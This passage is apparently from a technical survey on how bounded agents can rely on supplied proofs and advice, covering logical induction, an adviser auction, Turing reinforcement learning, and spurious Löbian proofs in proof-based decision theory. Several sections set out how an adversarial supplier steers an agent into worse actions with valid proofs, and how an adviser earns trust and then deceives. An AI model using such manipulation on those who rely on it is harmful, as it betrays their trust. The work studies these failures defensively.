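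*The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news*, a reply from 2023, gives a practical example. Two camps of news outlets each contain some accurate reporters who select what they report, and a reader who comes to believe one camp will trust most of its outlets and distrust most of the other camp's. The reply argues that a single story can move a rational reader from one camp to the other, and that working out which story should do so is intractable. It cites general results on the difficulty of updating networks of connected beliefs, but doesn't define this particular network or prove anything about it. One commenter objected that the result isn't very interesting if it follows only from the difficulty of updating on anything. The post's author answered that approximate updating is feasible if the probabilities in a network aren't too close to 0 or 1, and that the difficulty here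 comes from having two sets of beliefs that exclude each other. Another commenter pointed out that readers can often consult the court ruling or the text of the law, which includes what the outlets left out.

One reader doubted that honesty was the source of the problem in Demski's argument, and asked whether the listener could be confident that the speaker was listing theorems of PA but mistaken about whether some sentence T was one of them. Demski answered that a person could make this mistake but a Bayesian hypothesis can't, because it gives probability 1 to all its consequences at once, including those nobody has worked out. The theory therefore requires logical omniscience about what its own hypotheses predict, even though it doesn't require the listener to be logically omniscient about arithmetic. Demski agreed that the result is best read as a limit on how far one can improve Eisenstat's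 prior, and concluded that a bounded agent needs hypotheses that predict some things and leave others open, as the traders in a logical inductor do.

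## Learning which supplied results and advice to rely on

Most agents use the same supplier many times, so they can learn from its record how much to rely on it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that learns this way about mathematical statements. It uses a market in which many programs bet, each on whatever patterns it can find, instead of a single Bayesian listener.

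### A market in sentences

Every sentence has a ticket that pays a dollar if the sentence is true. The reasoner's credence in a sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell that ticket, so a credence of 0.7 on day n means that its ticket costs 70 cents that day.

The supplier in this model is the *deductive process*, a program that produces a finite set of sentences Dₙ on each day n. Each set contains the previous day's set. In the standard example, Dₙ contains all theorems of PA with proofs of at most n characters. The process could also be a community of mathematicians who add machine-checked proofs to a shared database.

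A *trader* is a program that submits a plan each day for how many tickets to buy or sell, depending on the prices. It must write day n's plan in time polynomial in n, and its orders may change only gradually as the prices change. If orders could jump, there might be no workable prices. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Traders who could switch abruptly would all want to buy at any price below 50 cents and all want to sell at any other price.

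To value a trader's tickets on day n, consider every way of making sentences true or false that agrees with Dₙ by propositional logic. Each gives the trader a possible net worth. A trader *exploits* the market if, over all days, its possible net worth never falls below some fixed level but has no upper limit. The *logical induction criterion* is that

no efficient trader exploits the market,

and a *logical inductor* is any computable series of prices that meets it.

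Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one ticket a day. If the supplier lists the sentence on day 10, the trader has risked about $5 by then. From that day on, the trader gains 50 cents a day without risk, so it exploits the market.

Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody proves. Suppose a trader buys ten tickets on A at 20 cents each and ten on B at 30 cents each, for $5. Once the supplier lists "A or B", the tickets are worth at least $10 in every remaining possibility, even if PA proves neither A nor B.

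### One day of trading

A simplified market with two traders shows how prices form. The ticket pays a dollar if 8,051 is composite. One trader knows only that 8,051 is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and values the ticket at 60 cents. The other has run a crude test that most composites fail and most primes pass. 8,051 failed it, so this trader values the ticket at 90 cents. Each wants to buy

5 × (its money in dollars) × (its own value − the price)

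tickets, and sells if the result is negative. The traders have $2 and $1, so their orders cancel at a price of 70 cents, which becomes the reasoner's credence. The next day the supplier lists "8,051 is composite", and the ticket pays out:

| Trader | Money before | Value it puts on the ticket | Order at 70 cents | Money after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the density of primes | $2.00 | 60 cents | sells 1 | $1.70 |
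| Uses the crude test | $1.00 | 90 cents | buys 1 | $1.30 |

Suppose the next ticket is on 8,077, which also fails the test, and the traders value it as before. The price is now 73 cents, because the trader with the better method has more money to bet. (8,077 is 41 × 197, so it will gain again.)

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm does this with every efficient trader. It lists them all and adds the kth on day k. It runs copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and shrinks a copy's orders whenever they could lose more than its budget. It gives the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b), which limits the combined losses of all the copies.

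On day n, the algorithm looks for prices at which the weighted orders together gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Because orders change gradually with prices, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. The combined gain over all days is then less than a dollar. No trader can therefore gain without limit while risking a limited amount, because the combined gain would then also be unlimited.

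### Believing results before the supplier proves them

Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but PA can't prove this in general. For each n, let Sₙ be the sentence "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n". Running the program on input n yields a PA proof of Sₙ, but the supplier may not finish that proof until day 10ⁿ.

A logical inductor doesn't have to wait that long. If the price of Sₙ on day n were below 95 cents infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy one ticket, wait for the supplier to list the sentence and collect the dollar, gaining at least 5 cents each time and never risking more than a dollar. The credence in Sₙ on day n must therefore approach 1. The same holds for any list of theorems that an efficient program can write down, however long their proofs are.

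Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proof. In their version, Hardy proves enough of these results that he starts to believe later ones he can't prove.

Suppose a program produces a table of claims, one in twenty of which is false. If no efficient method can pick out entries with a different error rate, even by watching the market's prices, the inductor's credence in each new entry approaches 0.95. If an efficient method can tell that some parts of the table are more reliable than others, the credences come to reflect the difference. An agent deciding whether to check a source can therefore get the error rate it needs from these credences.

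The theorem applies only if the deductive process eventually settles each claim and an efficient program can generate the claims. It therefore doesn't cover a source whose results each take far more computation to find than the traders have, though such sources are often the most worth consulting.

Logical inductors also do fairly well with reports that a proof exists. For an efficiently generated list of lemmas A₁, A₂, … and any computable function f, however fast it grows, the statements

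if Aₙ has a PA proof of at most f(n) symbols, then Aₙ

are all theorems of PA. Their proofs may be very long, but the statements themselves are quick to write down. The inductor therefore learns to believe the nth of them by day n. After that, a credible report that Aₙ has a proof of that length is nearly as good as a proof. Without a limit on the length, some doubt remains. If PA refutes A, then "if PA proves A, then A" amounts to saying that PA is consistent, and the inductor's credence in that never approaches 1.

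A logical inductor can also rely on computations that it has not yet carried out. Roughly speaking, if it learns that its future credence in a sentence will be at least 0.95, its present credence becomes at least 0.95, even if it previously thought the sentence unlikely. The exact theorem smooths the threshold because of sentences such as "my credence in this sentence tomorrow will be below 0.5". If the inductor learns that tomorrow's credence in that sentence will be exactly 0.5, it should conclude that the sentence is false.

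A supplier that chooses which theorems to list can't keep a logical inductor's credences swinging forever, though it can do this to the coherent agents of the trolling theorem. If the inductor's credence in A kept moving between 0.2 and 0.8, a trader could repeatedly buy at 20 cents and sell at 80, gaining 60 cents each time. This convergence result holds for every computable deductive process, so it covers a supplier that watches the prices before choosing what to list. But there is no limit on how long the credence may take to settle.

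### A false statement on the list

The inductor treats as true every statement that the deductive process lists. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes the lists as growing sets of "trusted statements". An entry comes with no proof, author or error rate, and the inductor never removes it.

Suppose the supplier lists all the theorems of PA and also the sentence "PA is inconsistent". Nearly everyone thinks this sentence is false, but PA can't refute it. A logical inductor exists for this list as for any other, and its credence in the sentence approaches 1. No trader can profit from the mistake, because the supplier will never list anything that contradicts the sentence. Accepting the sentence later leads to the same problem, because Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor for PA that conditions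 on an added sentence becomes a logical inductor for PA plus that sentence.

However, the damage is limited to sentences that PA leaves open. Anything that PA proves still follows from the longer list, and the list is consistent, so the inductor's credences still approach the truth about every sentence that PA can settle. These include whether 8,051 is prime and what any program that halts will output. One sentence that PA leaves open is that a program searching for a contradiction in PA will eventually halt. The inductor's credence in this sentence rises to nearly 1, although it also learns to give low credence to the program halting within any number of steps that it can compute.

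A false statement that PA can refute does more harm, because a single one removes every guarantee. Suppose the list contains "8,051 is prime". The supplier will eventually list its negation too, and then no assignment of truth values agrees with the list. Traders no longer have any possible net worth, so none can exploit the market, and any prices satisfy the criterion.

An agent that uses a logical inductor should therefore put only certified results on the list. It can leave claims from an unreliable source to the market, which assigns them probabilities based on the source's record, as with the table that was wrong about one claim in twenty.

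### Why nobody can use a logical inductor in practice

All these guarantees concern the long run. The credence in the nth theorem approaches 1 as n grows, but the theory sets no useful bound on how large n must be before the credence is accurate. One of the theorems is that a logical inductor remains a logical inductor if all its credences are set to zero on the 23rd day only. An agent therefore can't use the criterion to decide whether to believe today's credences.

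The algorithm is also extremely slow because it tries possible lists of prices until one works. For ten sentences priced to the nearest cent, there are 101¹⁰ lists, or about 10²⁰, and the algorithm must test each list it tries against up to 1,024 combinations of true and false. On later days it must handle more traders and more sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

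A logical inductor also can't concentrate on the sentence that matters for a decision. It prices whatever sentences its traders bring up. An agent could choose its actions by calculating expected utilities from these prices, but that requires estimates of what would have happened if it had acted differently, and the market never settles bets on those outcomes.

### Hypotheses that promise rewards

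*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids such estimates by judging advice only when the agent follows it. The agent faces a sequence of decisions. For each one, it chooses from a finite set of options, states the reward it expects, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A *hypothesis* is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward for each decision.

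The agent *rejects* a hypothesis in a round if the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. The agent *tests* it by taking the option it recommends. The record of a hypothesis is

the sum, over its tests, of (reward received − reward promised).

A *boundedly rational inductive agent* meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- If it rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, the record of that hypothesis falls without limit over the rounds in which it does so.

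The first condition stops the agent from claiming that it already does better than anyone could promise. The second stops it from continually turning down a better offer without evidence that the offer is false, which it can get only by continuing to test the hypothesis.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that comparing advisers by their average rewards can go badly wrong if the advisers face different problems. Suppose that an agent can choose between rewards of 0.6 and 0.9 on easy days, and between 0.2 and 0.4 on hard days. A good adviser always recommends the best option. A mediocre one recommends the worst option above 0.5, or the best option if none is above 0.5. If the agent happens to test the good adviser only on hard days and the mediocre one only on easy days, their averages are 0.4 and 0.6, so the mediocre adviser looks better.

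Promises solve this problem because the agent can compare an adviser's results with what it promised. The good adviser promises 0.9 on an easy day and 0.4 on a hard day. It keeps its promise every time, so its record never falls below zero and the agent can reject it only finitely often. Similarly, we can judge a surgeon who takes the hardest cases by how well the results match the surgeon's forecasts, rather than by how many patients survive.

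### An auction among advisers

An agent can meet both conditions by holding an auction before each decision. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it predicts, or its whole balance if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. It then deducts the bid from that hypothesis's account and adds the reward it receives.

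Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance every round, for example 1/(t × i²) for the ith hypothesis in round t. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so even one with a terrible record can eventually accumulate enough for another test. But the allowance per round shrinks towards zero, so these tests become rarer.

Suppose the first hypothesis on the list always promises 1 but its advice yields only 0.2, while another promises 0.5 and yields 0.5. Whenever the first hypothesis has slightly more than 0.5 in its account, it outbids the reliable one, pays about 0.5 and gets back 0.2. It must then save another 0.3 from its allowance before it can outbid the reliable one again. Between round 1,000 and round 1,000,000 its allowance comes to about 6.9, enough for 23 tests. The agent forgoes about 7 units of reward in these tests, compared with the roughly 500,000 it earns over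 the same period.

The allowances also limit the agent's overestimates. Once an account has been positive, it never falls below zero, so the total winning bids can exceed the total rewards by at most the sum of the allowances. After a million rounds, that sum is less than 24, so the agent has overestimated its reward by less than 0.000024 per round on average.

This agent takes far less computation to run than a logical inductor. If every hypothesis runs within some time limit, the agent's running time need only exceed that limit by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. Except in trivial cases, the agent does need some extra time. Otherwise, some hypothesis could compute the agent's choice in advance, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would keep rejecting this hypothesis without ever testing it.

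### Betting on digits of π

Suppose that in round t the agent chooses between a sure reward xₜ and a bet that pays the 2ᵗth binary digit of π. Calculating the digit soon becomes impossible, and most people would say that an agent that can't predict the digits should take the bet when xₜ is below 1/2 and the sure reward when it is above.

Two kinds of hypothesis are enough for the agent to learn this. One always recommends the sure reward and promises xₜ. Its promises are always kept, so after some point the agent's estimate must always be at least xₜ. The other always recommends the bet and promises slightly less than 1/2, say 0.49. If the digits look random to the agent, tests of this hypothesis yield 0.5 on average, so its record rises by about 0.01 per test and the agent can't keep rejecting it. The agent also can't keep rejecting a hypothesis that recommends the bet and promises any other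 value below 1/2, such as 0.499.

The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least the larger of 1/2 and xₜ, and since it isn't allowed to overestimate on average, it must earn at least that much on average. Suppose xₜ alternates between 0.3 and 0.6. Always taking the sure reward earns an average of 0.45 per round, and always betting earns 0.5. The agent has to average at least 0.55. If it can't predict the digits, it can reach that average only by betting when the sure reward is 0.3 and declining the bet when it is 0.6.

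The sure reward illustrates a general guarantee. Suppose that in each round t the agent can easily identify an option that gives a reward of at least Lₜ whenever the agent takes it, where Lₜ is easy to compute. Then in the long run the agent's average reward is at least the average of the Lₜ. The proof uses a hypothesis that recommends this option and promises Lₜ, so the reward is never less than promised. A similar theorem covers options whose rewards look random to the agent but have an average that is easy to compute.

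The guarantee holds even if the reward depends on the agent's own choice. Suppose the agent must choose between a certain 1/2 and an offer that is worth 1 if the agent is going to turn it down and nothing if the agent accepts it. A logically omniscient agent that always picks the best option contradicts itself, because knowing its choice would make it choose differently. The inductive agent finds that the second offer pays nothing whenever it accepts, and settles on the certain 1/2 in nearly all rounds.

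### Following advice without being able to check it

Suppose Moriarty gives Watson a new logic puzzle every day. Each puzzle has ten possible answers. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and declining to answer earns 0.3. Each puzzle comes with an unsigned note that proposes an answer. Watson can't solve the puzzles or verify the notes before answering.

One hypothesis recommends the answer on the note and promises 0.9. If the notes are right 95% of the time, with no pattern that Watson could find, its record gains 0.05 per test on average, so Watson must eventually earn at least 0.9 per round. Hypotheses with promises closer to 0.95 raise this minimum towards 0.95. If the notes are right only 20% of the time, the hypothesis loses about 0.7 per test, runs out of money and seldom wins another auction. Watson will then nearly always decline. If only the notes in blue ink are reliable,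 a hypothesis that follows just those notes will do well.

Watson only needs to find out afterwards what he earned; he doesn't need a proof, a theory of who writes the notes or a credence in any answer. The amount of computation that went into the notes doesn't matter either. Oesterheld and colleagues allow the description of an option to contain outside information, such as the remark that the trillionth digit of π is 2. A hypothesis must be able to read such a remark quickly, but it doesn't have to be able to derive it. The agent can therefore learn to rely on a supplier far more powerful than itself. The theorems about efficiently generated claims don't establish this for a logical inductor.

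In return, the agent learns much less about mathematics. Logical inductors come to have coherent credences. For example, their credences in mutually exclusive sentences come to add up to at most 1. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether their criterion can be changed to give such coherence. They conjecture that one could use a logical inductor that sometimes acts at random to build an agent that meets their criterion.

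### A choice that comes only once

None of this helps Watson with the bomb, because an agent can do anything in its first million rounds and still meet the criterion later. Even for bets on digits of π, the theory requires only that the agent learn the right odds eventually.

Watson could rely on what he learned from the harmless puzzles if the note on the day of the bomb came from the same source, and the source treated that day like any other. But Moriarty could leave a hundred correct notes and then a false one.

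The auction doesn't prevent this. Suppose an honest adviser always promises 0.8 and delivers it. A dishonest one promises 0.81 and delivers 0.9 for a hundred rounds, saving 9 in its account. It can then win 11 more rounds while delivering nothing. The agent still earns 90 over 111 rounds, or about 0.81 per round, which is slightly more than the honest adviser would have given it. But a good average doesn't protect Watson if his survival depends on one of the last 11 rounds.

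Testing can also kill the agent. If a hypothesis repeatedly recommends drinking from an unlabelled bottle and predicts a reward of 1, the criterion requires an agent that expects less to drink from it eventually. If the bottle contains a fatal poison, the agent cannot learn from the test.

Even when the agent survives its mistake, the criterion may not count it as one. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent tries to maximise the reward for the present decision, ignoring any effect on later ones. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.9 every day, while another gives 1 today but leaves the agent with only zero-reward options afterwards. An agent that takes the second option and then correctly expects no further reward still meets both conditions. For irreversible choices, an agent needs advice that it can check beforehand, or a reason to trust the supplier that doesn't depend on trying the advice.

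### An agent that can run programs

In 2019 the researcher Vanessa Kosoy sketched *Turing reinforcement learning*, a design that connects a learning agent to a computer. The agent can have the computer run any program it chooses for a limited time, and it assumes from the start that the answers will be consistent with one another. Its hypotheses about the world can refer to programs, for example "this light goes on exactly when that program outputs 1", and need not describe the rest of the world.

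The designer of an ordinary reinforcement learner decides in advance which hypotheses the agent will consider, and so how it will use its computing time. Kosoy's agent can choose which programs to run and when, so it takes computing time into account in its own decisions, which neither a logical inductor nor the auction does.

Kosoy used this to explain how an agent could benefit from thinking before it has to act. Suppose a machine displays a number each day and pays the agent for correctly predicting whether a light will go on. The light goes on when the number is prime. Trial division is a short program, so the agent can find this rule after relatively few days. But when the numbers get large, trial division is too slow to give an answer in time.

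A fast test for primes would solve the problem, but it is a longer program. Very roughly, if each day's observation rules out half of the remaining programs, finding a program of 200 binary digits takes 200 days and finding one of 5,000 digits takes 5,000. The agent can shorten this by using its spare time to have the computer run both programs on thousands of small numbers, which shows that they agree on those numbers. After 200 days of observation and some nights of computing, the agent has a rule that it can use in time, though it has no proof that the two programs agree on large numbers.

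Kosoy hoped to prove that the number of observations of the world an agent needs depends only on how complicated the physical part of a hypothesis is, and that the number of computations it needs depends only on how complicated the mathematical part is. Kosoy called the idea half-baked and had not worked out the details.

Abram Demski and Kosoy disagreed about whether such an agent needs logic. Demski wanted to model how people judge the plausibility of mathematical statements. In Demski's view, an agent can practise on programs short enough to run and use what it learns to judge harder ones that it can't run. Demski granted that logical induction is too slow to be the method people use, but valued it as a first account of what it would mean to make these judgements well. Kosoy agreed that practising on easier programs was useful but thought the agent could do so without proving theorems.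 The ability to prove theorems in Peano arithmetic would make the agent too slow to be practical, and Kosoy doubted it would add anything a simpler design couldn't provide.

Kosoy's agent assumes that the computer's answers are correct. This is reasonable if the agent runs the computer itself. If someone else ran the programs, the agent would need certificates that the outputs are correct, or would have to treat the computer's reliability as another hypothesis to test.

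## Supplied proofs about the agent's own choice

Checking a proof normally protects an agent from a dishonest supplier, but it doesn't protect against some proofs about what the agent will do. A supplier can give an agent a valid proof that the worse of two actions is the best one, where the theorem is true only because the agent acts on the proof.

### Choosing an action by proof

In *proof-based decision-making*, an agent knows its own program and the world's program, and acts on a proof that one action is best. The world's program runs the agent's program as one of its steps and then works out a payoff. The agent that Vladimir Slepnev described in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010) searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of sentences of the form

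if the agent takes action a, it gets u.

When the search ends, it takes the action for which it has proved the highest payoff.

It is odd that this works. The agent takes only one action, so the "if" part is false for every other action, and in logic, any "if" sentence with a false "if" part is true. For example, if the agent will take action 1, then "if it takes action 2, it gets a million" and "if it takes action 2, it gets nothing" are both true.

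Slepnev's agent is safe because it always goes for the highest payoff. If it could prove that it won't take action 2, it could go on to prove that action 2 pays a million, and would then take action 2. PA would have proved a falsehood. So if PA proves only truths, the search never turns up a proof that the agent will avoid some action. (The length limit has to leave room for the extra step.)

Slepnev remarked that a "listener", an agent that takes its proofs from outside sources such as books on game theory, might be closer to reality than an agent that finds all its proofs itself.

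### A supplier that looks for only one theorem

Fallenstein was the first to point out that a listener of this kind is in danger. Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, made the danger exact with three short programs. (UDT is updateless decision theory.)

- The world pays 5 if the agent takes action 1 and 10 if it takes action 2.
- The agent checks whatever proof it receives. If the proof is valid and its conclusion is "if the agent takes action a it gets u, and if it does not, it gets at most u", the agent takes action a. Otherwise it decides by its own means.
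- The supplier goes through all possible proofs in order, looking only for a proof of a statement X, and gives the agent the first one it finds.

X is the statement

if the agent takes action 1 it gets 5, and if it does not, it gets at most 5.

A proof can't be long enough to contain a description of itself, so X refers to the proof indirectly, as whatever the supplier's program produces.

X looks false, since action 2 pays 10. But consider what would happen if PA proved it.

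1. The supplier goes through every proof, so it would find a proof of X and give it to the agent.
2. The agent would check the proof, find it valid and take action 1.
3. The world would pay 5, which makes the first half of X true.
4. The second half would be true as well, because its condition, "if the agent does not take action 1", would be false.
5. So if X is provable, X is true. PA can carry out this argument, which only traces what three known programs do.
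6. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves X.

The supplier's search succeeds, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 5.

The proof is valid, so checking it more carefully would not help. The second half of X is true only because the agent never takes action 2. The agent needed to know what it *would* get by taking action 2, and it can't learn that from X. A proof that an action is best is *spurious* if it is valid only because the agent acts on it.

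X would have been false with a different supplier. If the supplier had looked for a proof that action 2 pays 10 and that the alternative pays at most 10, it would have found a short one just by examining the world's program. The agent would then have taken action 2, and PA could not have proved X.

The damage is not limited to 5. There could be a third action that loses the agent a million, and the supplier could look for a proof of "if the agent takes action 3 it loses a million, and if it does not, it does no better". The same six steps show that PA proves this too, so the agent takes action 3.

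Slepnev's supplier needs exponential time because it searches blindly. Slepnev asked whether a supplier could write the proof directly by following the steps of Löb's theorem, and a reader sketched a program that would do this. The supplier also doesn't need an unlimited search. Critch's version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which shows that two copies of FairBot cooperate, also applies to a supplier that stops after some large number of symbols.

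### Nesov's diagnosis

Vladimir Nesov, whose questions had prompted the example, attributed the harm to the combination of a supplier that ignores ordinary proofs and an agent that acts on whatever the supplier finds. An ordinary search would stop at the first proof that some action is best. Step 1 would then fail, because even if X were provable, the search might find the proof in favour of action 2 first. This supplier rejects every proof except a proof of X, so if X is provable, a proof of it will reach the agent. Step 1 therefore holds, and Löb's theorem implies that X is provable. Nesov called this "motivated skepticism" and concluded that such a supplier could argue an agent into doing anything.

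An agent that scored its suppliers by how often their statements are true would not detect a misleading one. One reader of Slepnev's 2010 post imagined a module that supplies probabilities instead of proofs, in a world where action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5. The module assigns 99% probability to both "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 1" and "if the agent takes action 2, it gets 5". The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both sentences are then true, the first because the agent didn't take action 1.

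### Spurious proofs by accident

An agent can also find a spurious proof on its own. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 pays more than taking the $10, and takes the $10 if it doesn't find one. If it searches for long enough, it proves "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0", and takes the $5. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) likewise notes that, for agents that obey proofs of what they will do, it makes no difference whether an adversary presents the proof or the agent thinks of it.

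This agent looks only for reasons to take the $5. Another agent might search for proofs in favour of either action, shortest first, and act on the first one it finds. In the simple world it would take the better action, because the ordinary proof is only a few lines long. But Slepnev warned that this depends on the world's program staying simple. If the world runs a billion steps of computation before paying 10 for action 2, the ordinary proof may become very long, because it has to establish what that computation produces. The spurious proof stays about as long as before, because the agent never takes action 2 and so the proof doesn't need to cover the computation. A designer who makes the agent try short proofs first, just to save time, may therefore end up with an agent that takes action 1.

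Slepnev added that if the long computation ends with a payoff of 0 instead of 10, action 1 really is better. The agent may still choose it because of the spurious proof, so a good result doesn't show that the agent reasoned well.

The warning is informal and hard to make exact. Löb's theorem applies only if PA can prove that, if X is provable, the agent will act on X and not on another proof it finds earlier. A reader called gRR tried several times to write a world program that would ensure this. Slepnev found gaps in some of these attempts, including one that required the agent to assume that its own proof system is consistent. gRR withdrew another attempt because its world behaved the same way whatever agent it contained.

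### Choosing the order of the search

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, determined exactly when a fixed search order causes problems for one class of agents. These agents have a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device they can use to find out whether any sentence has a PA proof. For each action, the agent checks the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that PA proves the action would bring. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff.

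Suppose an agent facing Slepnev's payoffs tries 5 first for action 1 and 0 first for action 2. If PA proved that the agent won't take action 2, it would also prove "if the agent takes action 2, it gets 0". The agent would then record 5 for action 1 and 0 for action 2, and would take action 1. So if PA proves that the agent won't take action 2, the agent won't take it. By Löb's theorem, PA does prove that the agent won't take action 2, and the agent ends up with 5. The halting oracle doesn't prevent this failure and if anything makes it easier to derive, because the agent is sure to find any proof that exists.

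Now suppose the agent tries 10 first for both actions. If PA proved that the agent won't take action 2, the agent would record 10 for action 2 and take it, so PA would have proved a falsehood. If PA is sound, it has no such proof, and the agent records the true payoffs and takes action 2. Benson-Tilsen proves that starting every search with the highest possible payoff (or with a made-up value above all the real ones) is the only order that guarantees the best action whatever the payoffs are. Slepnev's 2010 agent was protected in much the same way, because it took the highest payoff it could prove.

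The billion-step world already gives reason to doubt that an agent should trust the argument with the shorter proof. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* shows that proof length doesn't reliably separate the real consequences of an action from spurious ones.

### Taking any action the agent proves it will not take

Nesov proposed a more direct repair, known as "playing chicken with the universe". Before doing anything else, the agent checks each action for a proof that it won't take that action. If it finds one, it takes that action at once.

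This defeats Slepnev's supplier. PA proves, from the world's program alone, that action 2 yields 10. If PA also proved X, the statement that any action other than action 1 yields at most 5, it would also prove that the agent doesn't take action 2. The agent would find that proof and take action 2, so PA would have proved something false. So if PA is sound, there is no proof of X for the supplier to find.

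Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) gives this agent an oracle for the check, and shows that it then acts on the true payoff of every action, provided PA can prove those payoffs. But a halting oracle can't exist as a program. Vladimir_Nesov's *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012) describes a version for agents without one. Suppose the ordinary proofs of each action's payoff take at most 1,000 symbols. The agent first searches all proofs up to a little over 2,000 symbols for one that it won't take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action. Otherwise, it chooses an action based on the payoffs it can prove in up to 1,000 symbols.

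The agent could no longer find a proof that action 2 yields 0, because combining it with the ordinary proof that action 2 yields 10 would give a proof of a little over 2,000 symbols that the agent doesn't take action 2. The agent would have found that proof in its first search and taken action 2.

The agent has to know in advance how long the ordinary proofs are, and in the billion-step world it may not know this. A commenter noted that changing the limit changes the agent's program, which could lengthen the proofs about it. For some designs, then, no limit may be high enough. Nesov agreed that this was possible, though in the example the ordinary proofs don't depend on the agent's program.

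The rule also requires much more computation from an agent that relies on a supplier, because the agent has to search blindly through all proofs of 2,000 symbols in addition to quickly checking the proof it received. In Slepnev's example, a precaution that takes less computation would be enough. Given a proof of X, the agent could add the fact that action 2 yields 10, conclude that it won't take action 2, and then take action 2. But this works only if the agent can prove that action 2 yields 10, and an agent that can prove that easily hardly needs the supplier.

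Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unappealing because the agent sabotages its self-knowledge, and because it isn't clear that an agent able to rewrite its program would keep the rule. The rule also creates new spurious proofs, which is a worse problem. In *Troll Bridge*, Demski presents an example due to Sam Eisenstat. An agent gains 10 by crossing a bridge and nothing by staying on its side. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent loses 10 instead. The agent is certain of everything it can prove and maximises expected utility, except that it immediately takes any action to which it assigns zero credence. The troll considers that exception a bad reason to cross.

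Suppose the agent can prove in PA that crossing leads to a loss of 10, but it crosses anyway. Crossing can't have looked better than staying, so the exception must have made it cross, and the troll blows up the bridge. So if PA proves that crossing leads to a loss of 10, it does lead to that loss. By Löb's theorem, PA proves it, and the agent stays where it is. If PA is sound, the exception would never have applied, and the bridge was safe. The agent would refuse to cross even if it stood to lose only 0.000001 in the explosion, so it isn't just being cautious about a small risk.

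One commenter thought a simpler version of this reasoning was sane. If an agent crosses only when it has proved that crossing is good, and it does cross, then it must have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent agent can do. Demski answered with an example from chess. A player working out where a move leads shouldn't start by assuming that only a mad player would make it. Otherwise the player may avoid a good move because it looks mad, when it looks mad only because the player avoids it.

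### Occasional random actions

An agent can also sometimes act at random, which researchers call *epsilon-exploration*. If Slepnev's agent picks an action at random in 1% of rounds, some of those rounds will end with action 2 and a payoff of 10. X is then no longer true in general, so PA can't prove it if PA is sound.

But randomness alone isn't enough, because the supplier can switch to the statement "if this is not a random round, then X". An agent that knows when a round isn't random, and accepts the statement as a reason to act, takes action 1 in all those rounds, and the proof by Löb's theorem still works. Demski and Garrabrant make the same point about an agent that is only 95% sure of its situation, since the spurious proof can apply within the 95%. Exploration helps only if the agent learns from it, so the agent must not be able to tell beforehand whether it is about to explore. Otherwise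 it can treat the random rounds as a separate case, irrelevant to the others.

An agent that does learn finds out that action 2 pays 10. According to *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, an exploring agent based on a logical inductor eventually takes the $10 in all but a small fraction of rounds, and how often it explores determines that fraction. The auction among advisers gives similar protection without random choices, because the agent can't keep turning down an adviser that recommends action 2 and promises slightly less than the action pays. Neither method helps with a decision the agent faces only once.

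An agent can also draw the wrong conclusions about deliberate actions from the results of random ones. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an applicant for a job as a security guard faces an interviewer who can read the applicant's program. A theft in a rare random round may go unpunished because nobody could have predicted it. If the applicant concludes that stealing is worthwhile and plans to steal, it won't get the job.

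The troll can adapt by treating random exploration as a bad reason to cross. Demski reports that an exploring agent based on a logical inductor may then cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the spurious proof and stops crossing.

### Theorems that do not mention the agent

An agent might try to avoid these problems by accepting only theorems that don't mention its own action. It can accept that 8,051 factors as 83 × 97, since nothing it does will affect that, although a supplier could still steer its credences by choosing which such theorems to show it. It is harder to recognise which other theorems are equally harmless.

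Filtering a prover's output by its wording is too weak. In the discussion of Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), Scott Garrabrant points out that a prover that can't output "I take the $5" might still output "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2", which works just as well in the proof by Löb's theorem.

A supplied proof can still harm the agent even if every sentence about the agent, however worded, is excluded. Suppose Slepnev's supplier looks only for a proof of "the world pays at most 5", which refers only to the world. The agent already knows that action 1 pays 5. If it received such a proof, it would conclude that no action can do better and take action 1. The world would then pay 5, so the sentence would be true. By Löb's theorem it is provable, and the agent loses 5.

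The supplied proof can also be about another agent. In an example from Garrabrant, the agent has a twin that runs the same program, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Suppose each accepts any valid proof about the other, and each has a supplier that looks only for a proof that the other takes the $5. An agent that receives this proof will take the $5, because it would get nothing by taking the $10. The twin reasons the same way, so if the theorem is provable, it is true. Both take the $5, although they could have had $10 each. To screen out such theorems, the agent would have to recognise every program that behaves as it does, and no program can do that in general.

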